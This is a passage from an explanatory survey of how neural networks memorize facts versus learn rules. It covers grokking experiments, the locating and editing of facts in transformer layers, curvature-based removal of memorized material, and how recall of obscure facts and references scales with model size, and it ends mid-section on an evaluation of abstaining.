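Doubling the training data made the network generalize about four times as fast, while doubling its width made it generalize only 1.2 times as fast. The fitted power law accounts for 73% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The training data were a share of a small, finite table, up to 97% of it in some runs. A language model can't be trained on 97% of all possible sums, so we can't tell much from the exponent about how quickly more text would teach it arithmetic.

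Kataria's results also support the efficiency account. Almost all networks generalized when weight decay was 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. In each of 14 runs with a clear delay, the overall size of the weights was smaller when the network generalized than when it had fitted its training data, typically 42% of the earlier value.

Song and Ye asked how large a transformer must be to grok. They trained models on half of each division table and recorded how many epochs the models took to answer 99% of new pairs correctly. They then timed how long models of the same size took to memorize random labels containing just as many bits. They fitted these times with

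epochs to generalize = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.45) · P^(−1.11)

epochs to memorize = 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

where p is the modulus, P is the number of parameters, and f is the number of bits in the training data divided by the number the model can store. For division modulo 113, these formulas give a model with 150,000 parameters about 170 epochs to learn the rule and about 880 to memorize. It should learn the rule first and show no delay. With 300,000 parameters, the times are about 80 and 50 epochs, so the model should memorize first and grok later. Larger models learn the rule faster too, but their memorization speeds up even more.

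The model size at which the two measured times cross was closely related to the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten values of p, but grokking typically began at about 32% fewer parameters than predicted. The formulas imply that when p is above about 168, the table is too large for any model to memorize before it learns the rule. This limit was only roughly right, because Song and Ye still found model sizes that grokked in all ten runs when p was 173, 181 and 191, though none at 193, 197 or 199.

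The number of parameters mattered much more in these experiments than in Kataria's. By Song and Ye's formula, doubling it more than halves the time a model takes to generalize. Kataria's widest network has nearly ten times as many parameters as the narrowest, but by Kataria's formula it generalizes only about 1.5 times as fast. That estimate is rough because it rests on three widths, and Kataria did not test transformers. The finding that data matter far more than size may therefore not hold for other designs.

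### Grokking does not require a full memory

Morris and colleagues, who measured the capacity of language models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, write that "grokking" begins when that capacity is full. Song and Ye's experiments contradict this for modular arithmetic. They measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in their own models, so about 55,000 parameters are enough to store half of the division table modulo 113, which contains about 43,000 bits. Yet models with well over that capacity learned the rule immediately, and even larger ones grokked.

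A delayed jump in test accuracy requires spare capacity, because the network has to fit its training examples before it learns the rule. Nanda and colleagues' network had about 230,000 parameters. At 0.785 bits per parameter, it could have stored about 180,000 bits, seven times as many as its training pairs contained.

Morris and colleagues use the word "grokking" more loosely, for an improvement between models trained on datasets of different sizes rather than a delayed jump within a training run. Their explanation, a shortage of space, may still be right for web text, and it also fits some of Song and Ye's results. For several values of p, the smallest models that learned the division table had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to store the training half. A shortage of space may therefore push a network towards a rule, but weight decay can do so even when there is plenty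 of room.

### Rules that apply to stored facts

A modular addition table contains no arbitrary facts, but a language model often has to apply a rule to arbitrary facts it has stored. If it knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to work out when Barack's wife was born. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a transformer can learn to do this without writing out the intermediate step.

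In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts linking 2,000 invented entities, and on many two-step questions that each combined two facts. However, 5% of the facts never appeared in these questions. The model fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, or some 23 passes through the data. At that point, it answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions correctly, even when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all questions of this kind correctly. But on questions built from facts that it had seen only on their own, accuracy stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

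Wang and colleagues examined the inside of the model to find out why. The lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle), and the upper layers look up the second (Michelle's year of birth). The model therefore needs a second copy, in the upper layers, of any fact it uses in the second step, as Johnston and colleagues' capacity measurements also suggested. During training, it makes these copies only for facts it needs in the second step.

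Grokking occurs because the rule requires storing fewer items than memorization does. In this experiment, the training data contained 7.2 two-step answers for every fact that appeared in them. A model that memorizes everything has to store about 314,000 items, while one that uses the rule needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. As the number of two-step answers per fact rises, memorizing requires more storage, while the rule requires hardly any more. With 18 answers per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data.

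Adding entities while keeping this ratio constant did not make the model generalize sooner relative to how fast it fitted its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the critical factor is the distribution of the data, not its size. This need not contradict Varma and colleagues. In modular addition, each new pair adds to what a network must store if it memorizes the answers, but the rule stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' task, new entities bring new arbitrary facts, which the model has to store even if it learns the rule.

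When trained to compare two entities, for example by age, the model again generalized only after long training, but it could also compare entities whose ages it had seen only as isolated facts. It looks up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so one stored copy of each age is enough. In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left some entities' values out of the training data and gave only comparisons with other entities. The model still compared pairs of these entities with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%, and it had worked out most of the missing values, which were not arbitrary because other facts determined them.

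### Limited transfer to new facts

One remedy for the problem with two-step questions is to use the same layers repeatedly, so that a single copy of a fact is available at both steps. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained a transformer that reuses its layers in this way on data similar to Wang and colleagues'. It fitted the data after about 100,000 training steps and, after about a million, could also answer two-step questions about facts it had seen only in isolation.

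He and colleagues then taught the model 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones to keep it from forgetting them. A fully general rule would have let the model use the new facts immediately. It often could when a new fact came first and an old one second. When the new fact came second, the model found the right intermediate entity but failed to give the right answer. It needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. The rule it had learned still depended partly on which facts it had practiced with.

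Better data could replace much of the training. When He and colleagues added questions that used the isolated facts in both positions, the model learned the same internal route within 300,000 steps and then handled new facts as well as the model trained for much longer. When they added questions that used these facts only in the second position, accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the model did not identify the intermediate entity along the way. Later, it could memorize new facts but not combine them with old ones. A late jump in accuracy therefore does not show that a model has learned the intended rule. He and colleagues tested only transformers that reuse their layers, so their results may not apply to standard transformers.

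### What carries over to language models

Large language models are unlikely to show a single sharp jump of this kind. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but it was weaker than in arithmetic and required an unusual setup. Varma and colleagues point out that a sharp jump requires just two kinds of solution, a table the network learns quickly and a rule it learns slowly, with nothing in between. Predicting ordinary text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and a model probably learns these at many different speeds.

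The amount of repetition is also unrealistic. Wang and colleagues' model went through its training data more than 1,000 times before it could answer nearly all the new two-step questions. Most facts appear far less often in ordinary text, and few texts state what follows from combining two of them. A language model may therefore store both facts without ever learning to combine them internally. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why language models carry out the first step of such a question more reliably than the second. More text of the same kind would not necessarily help, because it adds new facts along with new combinations.

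The tradeoff between storing answers and learning a rule is more likely to apply in other settings than the sudden improvement seen in grokking. A network benefits from learning a rule when the rule replaces many stored answers, and both more examples of the rule and longer training can help the network learn it.

### Tables without a rule

If someone fills a 113 × 113 table with random numbers from 0 to 112, there is no more efficient circuit for training to switch to. A network may memorize every entry it sees, but longer training, stronger weight decay or more parameters should never produce a delayed jump in accuracy on the others. Even after training on 95% of the table, it will get only about one in 113 of the remaining entries right, by luck. Nor should any of these changes help a network trained on a list of birthdays predict the ones it hasn't seen.

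The lack of a sudden jump in accuracy also doesn't prove that a table is arbitrary. Power and colleagues tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which takes only a few symbols to write down. Their networks memorized the training examples but failed to generalize within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. They write that, to such a network, "the data is effectively random".

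## Where facts and rules are found inside trained models

Researchers have tried to find out whether a language model uses different weights for storing facts and for applying rules. They usually change something inside a trained model and record which answers change.

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers process each token separately.

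### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described such a layer as a large set of memories, each with a key and a value. The input x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Leaving out a constant, the layer computes

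output = Σ max(0, x · kᵢ) · vᵢ

The key kᵢ determines which inputs activate memory i, and the value vᵢ is what that memory adds to the output. The factor max(0, x · kᵢ) is the activity of one neuron, so a layer has as many memories as neurons.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value memories in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of them favored the word that came next in the passage that best matched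 their key, compared with about 0.0004% expected by chance.

These memories don't hold one fact each. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual memory's top prediction. Some keys also detected general patterns, such as text that ends with a time range. A layer can therefore work as a memory without being specialized for arbitrary facts. Researchers still describe layers as memories, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with *sparse autoencoders*, a newer tool for splitting a model's activity into simpler features.

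### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a particular fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". Meng and colleagues ran it normally and saved all its internal states. They then added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one internal state to its saved value. The importance of that state is

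P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up a subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

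To test this, they changed individual facts by editing one feed-forward layer. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. They obtain a key k\* by averaging the layer's neuron activity at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random openings. They then search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". The layer's second weight matrix, W, turns keys into outputs, so they replace it with

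W + (v\* − W k\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Multiplying this new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarizes which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text and is used to keep the outputs for other keys as close as possible to their original values. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

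If causal tracing finds the weights that store a fact, edits should work best in the layers it picks out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, predicts correctly. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that researchers normally edit. Yet in every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

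Hase and colleagues found that in layer 6, the usual place to edit, the success of an edit had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing result. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. They then tried other kinds of edit. Success was related to the tracing result when the edit, like tracing itself, had to restore the correct answer from a noisy input. Even then, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose.

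Restoring a state shows that it carries enough information to help recover the answer, and a successful edit shows that the edited weights can control the answer. Neither result shows that those weights originally stored the fact, because an edit may add a new association that overrides the old one without removing it.

### Why stored facts resist a simpler description

Neel Nanda led earlier work showing that a network did modular addition using a few rotations. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain factual recall in a similar way. They studied how Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They isolated five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, that could look up the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name, but they could not explain how these layers did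 it.

In a later part of the series, the team at Google DeepMind argued that there may be little to explain about how a network recalls arbitrary facts. Any neuron can be described by a table of its activity for each athlete, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. In a network that classifies photographs, a neuron's table may have a much shorter description, such as "active when there is a vertical edge on the left", because edges also help to classify new photographs. No general feature of the inputs helps to predict arbitrary facts, so a neuron used to recall them can only be described by its full table.

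This applies the compressibility argument to the inside of a network. It rules out meaningful intermediate steps, but not a general scheme for packing facts into weights. The Google DeepMind team mention one possible scheme, in which each neuron makes a weak, independent prediction and the network adds the predictions up. They also grant that the sport an athlete plays is not purely arbitrary, because a surname alone gives some indication of it.

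Someone who understood how networks pack facts into their weights should be able to write such weights without training. Researchers have made this a public challenge, in which a small network must link random pairs of tokens to random labels. In their own attempt, they assign a set of neurons to each label and choose the weights so that all the neurons for the correct label are inactive. At a required accuracy of 90%, this design stores about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same size, although its capacity grows with size at nearly the same rate. Trained networks seem to mark the correct label with active neurons instead, so even a handwritten design that matched their capacity might not explain how they work. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes another method for constructing feed-forward layers that store chosen facts without training.

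### Separating weights by how widely the model uses them

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's weights into parts that many texts use and parts that few texts use, rather than looking for one fact at a time. It separates them by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction.

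For any one memorized passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the weights along them stops the model from reciting the passage accurately. These directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose moving the weights in one direction affects only one text in 100,000, with a curvature of 1,000, while moving them in another affects every text, with a curvature of 1. Averaged over all texts, the first direction has a curvature of only 0.01, while the second still has a curvature of 1. Weights that store particular passages should therefore lie in directions that look flat on average.

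Computing the full curvature of a large model is not feasible, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the inputs and the gradients, which show how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's outputs. They then found the main directions of the gradients, uᵢ, and of the inputs, vⱼ, with strengths λᵢ and μⱼ. Any matrix can be written as a sum of components built from these directions:

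W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢ · μⱼ. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept those with the highest curvature until they accounted for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The ranking doesn't require a list of memorized passages, though the researchers used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

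The clearest test used an image network whose training data separated the rule from the exceptions. Merullo and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images, then removed the flattest components from two layers. For the randomly labeled images, the share given the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network could thus classify most of the randomly labeled images correctly by the general pattern, but the stored exceptions had overridden it.

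Merullo and colleagues then edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In two of the weight matrices in each feed-forward layer, they kept the components that accounted for 60% of the total curvature.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
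| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8. The model could still find an answer in a text nearly as well as before, but it was clearly worse at recalling facts from its weights.

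Facts survived much better than recited passages, and common facts survived better than obscure ones. Accuracy fell by 78% on questions about who runs a company but barely changed on questions about the largest city in a country. Merullo and colleagues had only an approximate ranking of how common these kinds of fact were, taken from an earlier version of the model, but the pattern makes sense. Many texts use a common fact, so the weights that store it should look less flat than those that store an obscure one.

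### Arithmetic and memorized material

Arithmetic is rule-governed, like logic, but it suffered more from the editing than either logic or the recall of facts. In one word problem, the original model correctly added 20, 80 and 160 sheep to get 260. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning, including the correct products 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but gave the final sum as 220. On a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science hardly changed.

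Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many of the sums, or may calculate them with precise components that few other tasks require. Their data also suggest that arithmetic and recitation don't depend on exactly the same weights. Another editing method, trained on examples of passages to forget, cut recitation of similar passages to 6% but lowered the score on word problems only from 67.5% to 61.0%. However, that method removed less memorized material overall, since the model could still recite 60% of the historical quotations.

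Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) present evidence for narrow components in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how four language models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Like Meng and colleagues, they swapped internal states between runs, but they took the replacement states from a different sum. A few attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, carried the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer. When they replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts.

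Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. No such neuron can pick out 158 by itself, but neurons for other patterns favor other sets of answers. If one favored numbers ending in 8, for example, only 158, 168 and 178 would have support from both. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

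Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorize individual sums nor follow a single algorithm. Like these models, the network that learned to add by rotation combined partial evidence, but each of its dials applied one formula to all numbers, whereas a heuristic may cover only a narrow range. In the language model that they followed through training, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training.

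Some researchers describe the mechanism differently. Earlier work found periodic features, similar to those dials, in language models with extra training on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Merullo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add by trigonometry. Merullo and colleagues accept that flat directions could contain a precise structure of this kind and not just a collection of narrow patterns.

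On either account, a flat direction need not hold arbitrary facts. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues did the research, associates low curvature with memorized content and "other rarely-used patterns". The method therefore separates knowledge by how many texts depend on it, not by whether a rule determines the answers. These two divisions nearly coincided in the image network, because the pattern applied to most images and each exception to only one, but they did not coincide in the language model. Addition can be described by a short rule, but a model that adds with many narrow heuristics does not use that rule, and it would probably need more neurons to cover a wider range of numbers.

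### Removing weights altogether

Pruning means setting some of a model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the computation needed to run it. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used pruning to compare the recall of facts with the use of information in the prompt. They pruned models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

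| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions without a source text | 30% |
| Web questions without a source text | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 50% |
| Search questions with a source text | 60% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the source text | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | 60 to 70% |

A model given a source text might still answer from memory. The made-up answers rule this out because they contradict the real ones and appear only in the prompt. In the classification tasks, the prompt contained 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label, and the model had to label a new set of four numbers. A randomly generated rule determined the labels, so the model could not have memorized the answers in training.

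The pruning method may favor this result. It selects weights to remove by checking how well each layer reproduces its original outputs on a small sample of text. Weights that matter only for an obscure fact may hardly affect those outputs, so they can look dispensable. This would resemble how such weights look flat when Merullo and colleagues average curvature over many texts.

Jin and colleagues also pruned attention and feed-forward layers separately in a model with 13 billion parameters. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on trivia questions by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. Feed-forward layers contain more weights, so the same percentage removes more of them. But the two kinds of layer mattered about equally for learning a classification rule from the prompt, which suggests that the number of weights is not the whole explanation. These results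 support the view that feed-forward layers are especially important for facts, but show that using the prompt also depends on them.

Jin and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from one family, each trained separately on the same amount of data, to check that the difference was not specific to pruning. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced accuracy by more than 5% on factual questions asked without a source text. With a source text, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed for facts grows with the number of independent facts, while a fixed set of parameters may be enough to learn many different rules from a prompt.

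## How recall of obscure facts grows with model size

Outsiders rarely know what data a public language model was trained on, so they cannot count how often it was exposed to a fact, as researchers do in laboratory studies. Instead, they ask many models the same questions and look for what best predicts a correct answer.

How often a subject appears in training text was one of the first good predictors of whether a model would recall facts about it. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two findings from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the question's subject. Mallen and colleagues found that models answer reliably from memory only when the subject is popular. Kandpal and colleagues also found, according to Li, that accuracy on rare facts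 tracked the logarithm of model size, almost perfectly within one family of models.

Recall seems to depend on how often texts state the particular fact, not on how famous its subject is. Li compared questions about the names and founding years of institutions and places. For obscure subjects, with articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right. For prominent subjects, with at least 16 editions, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models also recalled the founding years of journals much better, and those of towns much worse, than the subjects' fame would predict. Li could not count how often the training data stated each fact, so this explanation is an inference.

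### A test with seven levels of obscurity

Li designed Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a test of 1,400 questions, to measure how many arbitrary facts a model knows. Many questions ask when an institution was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. A model that names only the right field, which it could guess, gets half a point.

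Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. The smallest has 500 million parameters, the fifth about a trillion, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question's tier depends on the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier contains questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li discarded questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, since these were probably ambiguous.

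Li then tested 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The results lie close to the line

accuracy = 0.24 + 0.159 · log₁₀(parameters in billions)

where the constant 0.24 follows from Li's published size estimates. The line gives a model with 10 billion parameters an accuracy of 40%, one with 100 billion 56%, and one with a trillion 72%. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

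The gain of about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase is an average over very different tiers:

| Tier | Gain in accuracy from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 7 points |
| 2 | 14 points |
| 3 | 28 points |
| 4 | 30 points |
| 5 | 22 points |
| 6 | 8 points |
| 7 (hardest) | 2 points |

Even small models can answer most of the easiest questions, and hardly any open model can answer the hardest. Accuracy in each of the seven tiers follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply over a different range of model sizes, and the average of these curves is nearly straight. Some of this regularity comes from the test's design, because Li sorted the questions by the size of model that could answer them. A test with more questions from the first and last tiers would produce a flatter line. But Li used only five of the 93 open models as reference models, and the line fits the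 others too. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three.

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the sample, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's laboratory finding that storage depends mainly on total parameters. But these percentages may overstate how much more total parameters matter, because the models vary less in active parameters, which makes the active count a weaker predictor.

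Extra computation when answering helped much less than extra parameters. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking, the text a model generates for itself before its final answer. Thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, about half of what the line predicts for doubling the parameters. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh.

### The densing law

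On many other tests, a new model can match an older one with far more parameters. According to the "densing law", capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months.

To test whether the law applies to obscure facts, Li fitted the accuracy of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to their size and release date together. In this fit, a tenfold increase in parameters added 14.9 points, so a doubling added about 4.5 points (14.9 × log₁₀ 2). If models gained the equivalent of a doubling every three and a half months, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.04 to 0.33).

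Li repeated the calculation with scores that developers had published for four other tests:

| Test | Content | Open models | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | obscure facts | 100 | +0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 30 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 25 | +0.82 points |
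| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 points |

Scores rose fastest on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning. They hardly rose on the two tests of factual recall, though the SimpleQA result is based on only ten models.

The confidence interval allows for some progress, up to about 4 points a year, which is as much as a model would gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters. Under the densing law, a year of progress should match the gain from having nearly 11 times as many parameters.

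Li attributes the flat trend to the fact that arbitrary facts cannot be compressed below a minimum number of bits. But this minimum does not determine how many bits a network stores in each parameter, or what share of its parameters it uses for facts. If newer models need fewer parameters for grammar and reasoning, they could use the rest to store more facts. The minimum therefore doesn't rule out better recall at a fixed model size, though Li's result is evidence that open models improved little in this respect over these three years.

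### Corrections to the first version

The first version of the paper drew attention mainly for its estimates of the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revised version, reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

One was in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a model that guessed often could end up with a negative score in the harder tiers. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code set them to zero. This raised small models' scores the most, because they guess more, and so made the line flatter. On a flatter line, a given high score corresponds to a much larger model.

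The two researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places shared a name. After correcting both problems, they estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. They did not trust this figure either, and took the size of the change as a sign that the method was unreliable for closed models.

The finding about time held in every check reported in the paper, including one that allowed each developer's models a different baseline. According to the paper, however, the densing law was never meant to cover the recall of facts, so Li's result limits the law's scope but does not refute it.

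The revised paper no longer penalizes wrong answers, so a model's score is the share of facts it gets right. Li also removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, which slightly improved the fit. The paper now gives ranges for the sizes of closed models. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, and even that may be too narrow, because only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion. Different penalties for wrong answers still change some estimates by a factor of two or three.

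### References that exist and references that don't

Smith and colleagues tested recall by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. A public database lists about 1.2 million works on the most common topic, climate change, and only 32 on the rarest, preventing school dropout in rural areas.

An automated service compared the title, authors, year, publication and identifier of 8,913 references with scholarly databases. Smith and colleagues' "quality" score for each reference combines how well these details matched and how relevant the work was to the topic. Smith co-founded the company behind the service, so the other authors checked its results against human judgments. The two agreed in 94% of cases, and the service never accepted an invented reference.

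The main analysis covers 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, none of them mixtures of experts. Average quality follows

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. For climate change, the formula gives a quality of 0.26 with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 with 405 billion. For rural school dropout, it gives 0.04 and 0.35.

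Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of works on the topic for another 18%. The remaining 40% has other causes. Llama models, for example, consistently scored above the overall trend for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models scored below it.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, and the service could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book with different publication years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Somewhat better models often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong. The share of references that the service could fully verify rose from 30% for Llama with 8 billion parameters to 72% for Llama with 405 billion.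 These results fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack capacity.

Smith and colleagues attribute the S-shape to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has independent directions. The concepts overlap, so recalling one also brings up traces of others. This interference is weaker in larger networks because they have more directions. With N directions, the typical overlap between two concepts is about 1/√N. The network can recall a concept if its signal is stronger than this noise, and concepts that are more frequent in the training data produce stronger signals. Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

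### What ten times the parameters buys

In the formula for references, multiplying P by ten adds 1.48 to the number inside σ. This multiplies the odds, quality / (1 − quality), by e^1.48, or about 4.4. A quality of 0.05 rises to 0.19, one of 0.50 to 0.81, and one of 0.90 to 0.98. A tenfold increase in P therefore raises quality most for topics that start in the middle of the range.

High reliability on rare topics requires a very large model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, while the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are only rough illustrations because the largest model in the fit has 405 billion parameters.

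On Li's test, each gain of 16 percentage points requires ten times as many additional parameters as the one before. Raising the score from 40% to 56% takes 90 billion more parameters, and raising it from 56% to 72% takes another 900 billion.

A long tail can produce such rising costs even if every parameter stores the same amount of information. Suppose that a model with ten times the parameters stores ten times as many facts, as laboratory studies suggest, and that models store the most common facts first. Suppose also that the facts people ask about follow the same kind of power law as in the singleton-rate calculation, with exponent k. If a model stores M facts, then

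share of questions about facts it has not stored ∝ M^(1−k)

In a database of scholarly concepts, Smith and colleagues measured k as 1.23. With that value, a model with ten times the storage makes about 41% fewer errors, and halving the errors takes about 20 times the storage. The larger model stores ten times as many facts, but the number of questions it answers correctly grows more slowly because people rarely ask about most of the additional facts.

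Larger models also correctly recalled references to less-cited papers. The median citation count of the papers that Llama 3.1 recalled was 2,419 with 8 billion parameters and 806 with 405 billion. Across ten models, the median fell by about 55% for each tenfold increase in parameters. Large models probably know papers that are more obscure than these figures suggest, because Smith and colleagues asked for only ten references per topic and a model may list the best-known ones first.

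### Knowing more and guessing less

Li's revised score treats a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" alike. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, count them separately. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, and they wrote 6,000 difficult questions with the help of an automated system. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer without looking anything up, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Two of the measures are

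accuracy = correct answers / all questions

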